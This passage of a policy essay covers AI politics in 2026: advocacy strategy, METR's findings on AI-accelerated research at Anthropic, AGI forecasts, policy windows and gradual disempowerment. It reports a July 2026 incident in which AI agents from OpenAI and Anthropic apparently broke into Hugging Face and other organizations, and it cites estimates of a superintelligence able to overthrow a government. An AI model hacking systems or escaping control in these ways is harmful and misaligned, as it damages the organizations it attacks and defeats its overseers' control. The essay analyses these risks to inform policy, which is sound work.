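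There seems to be no good study of whether expert groups lost access to officials in 2026. Elmore was on her way to meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and by the end of the year members of both parties supported bills on frontier AI. That doesn't look like a general loss of access, though some officials may have quietly stopped meeting with these groups. The year also didn't fully test Leicht's prediction, because the movement he warned about stayed small.

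### Other ways to organize

Leicht would rather have many narrow groups than one broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Unions could campaign in the same way for workers, and artists could campaign on copyright. Each group would speak for people with an obvious stake in its issue, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the others.

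A similar coalition defeated the 2025 moratorium, but it only had to block a proposal. If artists ask for copyright protection and parents ask for age limits, nobody in the coalition is asking for limits on superintelligence. Experts would have to add that demand, and a legislator could satisfy every organized group without accepting it.

Thane Ruthenis wants newspapers, podcasts and comedians to reach the public before protesters do. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), Ruthenis argues that researchers, officials and people who argue about AI online have mostly made up their minds. Ordinary people haven't, and many don't know that even the developers don't fully understand how their models work. Ruthenis reasons that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time. If people first hear about the issue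 from protesters, they may associate it with a "crazy fringe."

In the discussion that followed, one activist replied that big protests only grow out of small ones. Another remembered large German protests that hadn't started small. A third thought a small organization was useful mainly because it would be ready when something happened, as Germany's antinuclear movement was after Fukushima. A PauseAI organizer who hands out flyers reported that the strongest resistance came from people who thought social change was impossible, not from people who found the group strange. That is only one person's experience, but researchers could easily test Ruthenis's fear by showing some people a small AI protest and others a newspaper article, then giving both groups the same argument a week later to see which finds it more convincing.

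## Is there enough time, and will the public keep its leverage?

Even a well-run public campaign can be too slow. The test ban came nine years after the ash fell on the fishing boat, and frontier developers may need far less time to build transformative AI. They can also do much of the work where outsiders can't see it. And if AI later takes over most jobs, governments and companies may have less reason to care what ordinary people want.

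### Why insiders may decide

The best evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. In 2026 its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, examining internal test scores and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's conclusions appear at length in thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

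The estimate is uncertain, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. But even the low figure matters for politics. The next federal election is 23 months away. At twice the earlier rate, those months would bring almost four years' worth of progress at the old pace (23 × 2 = 46 months). At 1.3 times the earlier rate, they would bring two and a half years' worth, and at three times, almost six.

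METR thought AI itself caused most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting human researchers. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times as it learned more.

Skeptics doubt that the acceleration can continue for long. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes their arguments. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would be harder. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's findings contradict him, at least for Anthropic, though METR's main measure came from Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities. The argument about diminishing returns is still plausible.

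Most people can't observe this acceleration because the fastest progress is in models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three such models between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive, though the real figure may be much lower because people judge their own productivity badly. A legislator who looks only at released models could reasonably conclude that little has changed.

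Insiders also control much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of the company, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious argument, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial reason for secrecy.

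The public can also get a more reassuring account than insiders do. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, and METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and decided whether it had been reached.

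National security could keep voters out more completely. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that the Trump administration used export controls to restrain two of Anthropic's models over security concerns. Officials didn't need a new law to do this. If they classified frontier research, journalists would find it much harder to cover, and judges could dismiss lawsuits that threatened to expose state secrets. More than 100,000 people worked on the first atomic bombs, yet most Americans learned of the project only after Hiroshima.

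Frontier developers would find it hard to keep such a secret for years while they remain ordinary businesses. They need customers, and a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risks to investors. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Employees also leave and talk. One former Anthropic researcher accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives," according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. From January, congressional committees could subpoena the evidence that Anthropic redacted. But a fast-moving developer may need to keep a breakthrough secret for only a few months.

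### The political calendar and the forecasts

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Americans won't elect another until November 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. Forecasts differ on whether transformative AI will arrive before the 2028 election.

Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, expects "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) soon, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November, Legg had raised the estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50 percent, and provisionally to 65, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

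The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In November, Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, put the chance of that explosion above 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Legg and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because full automation is a much higher bar than minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expects full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, about 7 to 10 years before Erdil's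 median instead of 12 or 13.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed than either. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The table shows which kinds of public pressure might have time to work on each schedule.

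| When AI arrives | Federal elections before then | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year (Christiano's fast case) | None | Existing laws, hearings, urgent court orders, pressure from employees |
| End of 2027 (Legg's minimal AGI) | None | The same, plus state laws and perhaps one federal law |
| End of 2030 to end of 2033 (Legg's full AGI) | Two or three | A new president, a large movement, possibly a treaty |
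| 2040 (Erdil's median for full automation) | Six | Almost any route, including a movement that takes ten years to grow |

Someone who can't decide between Legg and Erdil would do better to divide their effort between laws that Congress could pass next year and organizations that will last than to plan only for the midpoint, around 2034. A campaign that matures in 2032 is useless if Legg is right, and a rushed compromise in 2027 may be a poor choice if Erdil is.

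Congress may have little time to pass AI legislation. Early in 2026, Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a brief opening would follow the midterms and close around late 2027, when presidential candidates start campaigning and would rather fight over AI than settle the issue. He also doubted that a separate bill on frontier safety would survive the bargaining, and advised attaching safety measures to popular causes. For example, a child safety bill could do more than set an age limit and also require tests for deception and flattery, which are problems in more powerful models too.

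Leicht thought the president would sign such a law, since a veto could hurt Vice President JD Vance's campaign. That seems less certain now that Trump has called the fears about AI a hoax. A law would also take time to have any effect. The European Union approved its AI Act in May 2024, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. An American law passed in October 2027 with the same delay would become enforceable around the end of 2029.

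### What a shock can speed up

Governments sometimes do in months what they have put off for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained this with the idea of a policy window. Officials notice a problem, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes, usually separately. When these come together, someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted. The window soon closes as attention moves elsewhere.

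In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open such windows. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, rare event that causes harm or suggests worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at almost the same time as policymakers, which gives insiders little chance to manage the news. Birkland also found that a disaster has more effect when an organized group is ready to use it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, and earthquakes led to more debate about solutions than hurricanes did.

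The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows that a shock can end a long political deadlock, but not immediately. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, partly because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress still took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act, even though it had years of earlier drafts and the ruined coastline was on television. The act, passed in August 1990, left the state laws in place.

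The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow, but nobody died and the victims were technology companies. The news came out in stages. OpenAI didn't know about the attack for roughly a week, according to a letter from ten members of the House. It disclosed the attack on July 21, and Anthropic reported on July 30 that its own models had broken into three organizations. The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the European Commission before telling the public.

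American legislators reacted quickly at first. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another six House members from both parties proposed independent testing by licensed auditors (Business Today, *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*). Lawmakers unveiled a bill on September 3 to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A week later, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

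Congress then slowed down. The ten House members warned their leaders that Congress "may not receive another warning shot." But the Speaker canceled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that lasted through the midterms. Hawley held a Senate hearing on September 30 and invited Sam Altman, who declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The kill switch bill was still pending in early December, but that was only four and a half months after the disclosure, so it is too early to say that the shock failed.

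Officials who already had the necessary powers got further. The Federal Trade Commission investigated both companies, and California's attorney general announced his lawsuit against OpenAI in November. In September, the private group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law, Liu reported. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It requested information from both companies in October and plans to open formal proceedings as early as December but may wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The EU law exempts some research, and the companies could cite that exemption in their defense.

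If AI is moving as fast as METR thinks, campaigners would do better to get broad powers into law before an accident than to rely on a good law afterward. Companies can also use the policy window after an accident, and one with a modest proposal ready can satisfy frightened legislators before anyone has drafted a stricter one. Branch (2026) noted in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the industry quickly announced joint work on cybersecurity. The voluntary accord at the White House came two months later.

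### Can one country's public affect AI built elsewhere?

The usual objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would continue. Senators disagreed about this at Hawley's hearing. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the delay. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and didn't slow down, a six-month pause would cut the lead to three months, while a one-year pause would put China three months ahead. The objection is much weaker against safety tests that take a few weeks. It is also weaker if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because a pause would slow them too.

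Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety reasons, somebody might steal the model or the methods for making it. So if the public won a pause without better security, the technology could end up with someone unwilling to wait.

People outside the United States have some influence over American AI. Developers want European customers, so they have a strong reason to obey the European Union's AI Act. But Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and he may retaliate. Americans have the most direct influence because several of the leading developers are in their country.

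China's public seems less worried about AI than America's. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference in China for safety over innovation. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly urban and educated people, and some respondents may avoid criticizing a technology their government promotes.

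Chinese officials respond to some public pressure. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and considerably more did when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Public anger has also influenced Chinese rules on algorithms. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), after a 2020 magazine article described how delivery apps pushed riders to rush dangerously, regulators included protections for such workers in new rules. But these complaints were about local services and a visible harm. Chinese citizens cannot reject a national AI strategy in an election, and the government suppresses independent movements.

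An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would answer the China objection better than a pause in one country. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Both China and Trump rejected the idea, according to material collected by Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and by The Indian Express. But an appeal from an American executive who also wanted to restrict China's access to chips is very different from an offer by the American government. Erdil and Kokotajlo made different forecasts but agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a treaty.

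Domestic pressure could help or ruin such a treaty. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that negotiators bargain both with each other and with the people at home who must accept the result. Suppose Washington wants Beijing to allow inspections of its data centers in return for a joint pause. If American voters insist on inspections, the president can truthfully say that the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the vote, would reject anything weaker. But if those voters have already forced an American pause, Beijing may see no reason to allow inspections to get one. And if they distrust China so much that senators would reject any deal, the two governments have no reason to negotiate.

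### Will the public keep its leverage?

Ordinary people have influence partly because powerful people need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose this influence without a coup or a hostile AI. People shape the economy, culture and the state through their votes, their purchases and their work. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments can function with less human cooperation. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in the others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying to weaken the rules that protect everyone else.

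*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares revenue from AI to revenue from oil. A government that taxes its people's wages has a reason to keep them educated and healthy. A government funded by oil can neglect them without losing much revenue, and Drago and Laine fear that revenue from AI will have the same effect. Their argument has some force in the United States, where individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024.

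Soldiers and police matter even more than taxpayers, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A government with obedient autonomous weapons wouldn't depend on their consent.

People can have political influence without working. Most pensioners earn no wages and can't strike, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. But their votes count only while officials, judges and soldiers accept the results of elections. The public may therefore keep a good deal of influence after AI has taken most office jobs, but lose much more of it if AI also takes over enforcement.

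The comparison with oil is also less certain than it sounds. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, and Drago and Laine themselves credit the strong institutions it already had. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took much more of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI and whether voters control them.

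AI could also help citizens by giving a tenants' group the kind of legal advice that only a large company can afford today. But Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a company or government that hands more decisions to AI may outcompete one that waits for people to understand them. Good legal advice doesn't help tenants much if nobody has to listen to them.

The public's influence may rise before it falls. Early job losses could anger many people, most of whom would still work, pay taxes and vote. If Erdil is right about full automation, they could have more than a decade to secure laws or a share of the income while they are still needed. On Legg's schedule they might have only a few years, though companies usually take time to replace staff even after a machine can do the work.

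Alaska shows that people can keep some control over wealth they don't produce. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore the dividend, but the legislature didn't pay the full amount he had promised.
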